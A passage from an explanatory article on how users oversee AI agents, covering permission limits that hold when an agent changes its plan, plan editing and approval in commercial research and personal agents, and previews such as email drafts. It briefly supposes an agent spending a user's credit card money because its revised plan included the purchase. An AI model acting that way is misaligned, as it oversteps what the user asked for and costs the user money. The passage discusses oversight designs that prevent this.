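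*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keeping the limits in place when the agent changes its plan. Under this approach, an agent with permission to use Eva's credit card could not buy something just because its revised plan included it.

### Plans and approvals in commercial products

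Commercial research agents have taken user input before starting work for a while, but they allow less editing. According to Feng and colleagues, Google's Deep Research could rewrite its plan in response to user comments, and OpenAI's deep research asked clarifying questions before it started. Neither let the user intervene in individual steps after that. GitHub's Copilot Workspace let programmers edit its plans directly, but GitHub ended that trial in May 2025. Companies change these features often, so the products may work differently in late 2026.

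*AgentClick* (2026) is an add-on for existing command-line agents. It gives users a separate screen where they can edit a plan or an email draft before the agent continues. An email draft is an unusually good preview because the user sees exactly what the agent will send.

Approval is more pressing for personal agents because they work in the background for long periods. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI's agents, called dots, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what a dot may do on its own and can set custom rules, and that there is a separate check before dots act. Such a check can stop a harmful action, but it is a preview only if the user sees what the agent is about to do.

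Rules set in advance reduce interruptions, but the user has to foresee what will matter. If Eva had told an agent to ask before any payment over €300, it would have booked the €280 room without asking.
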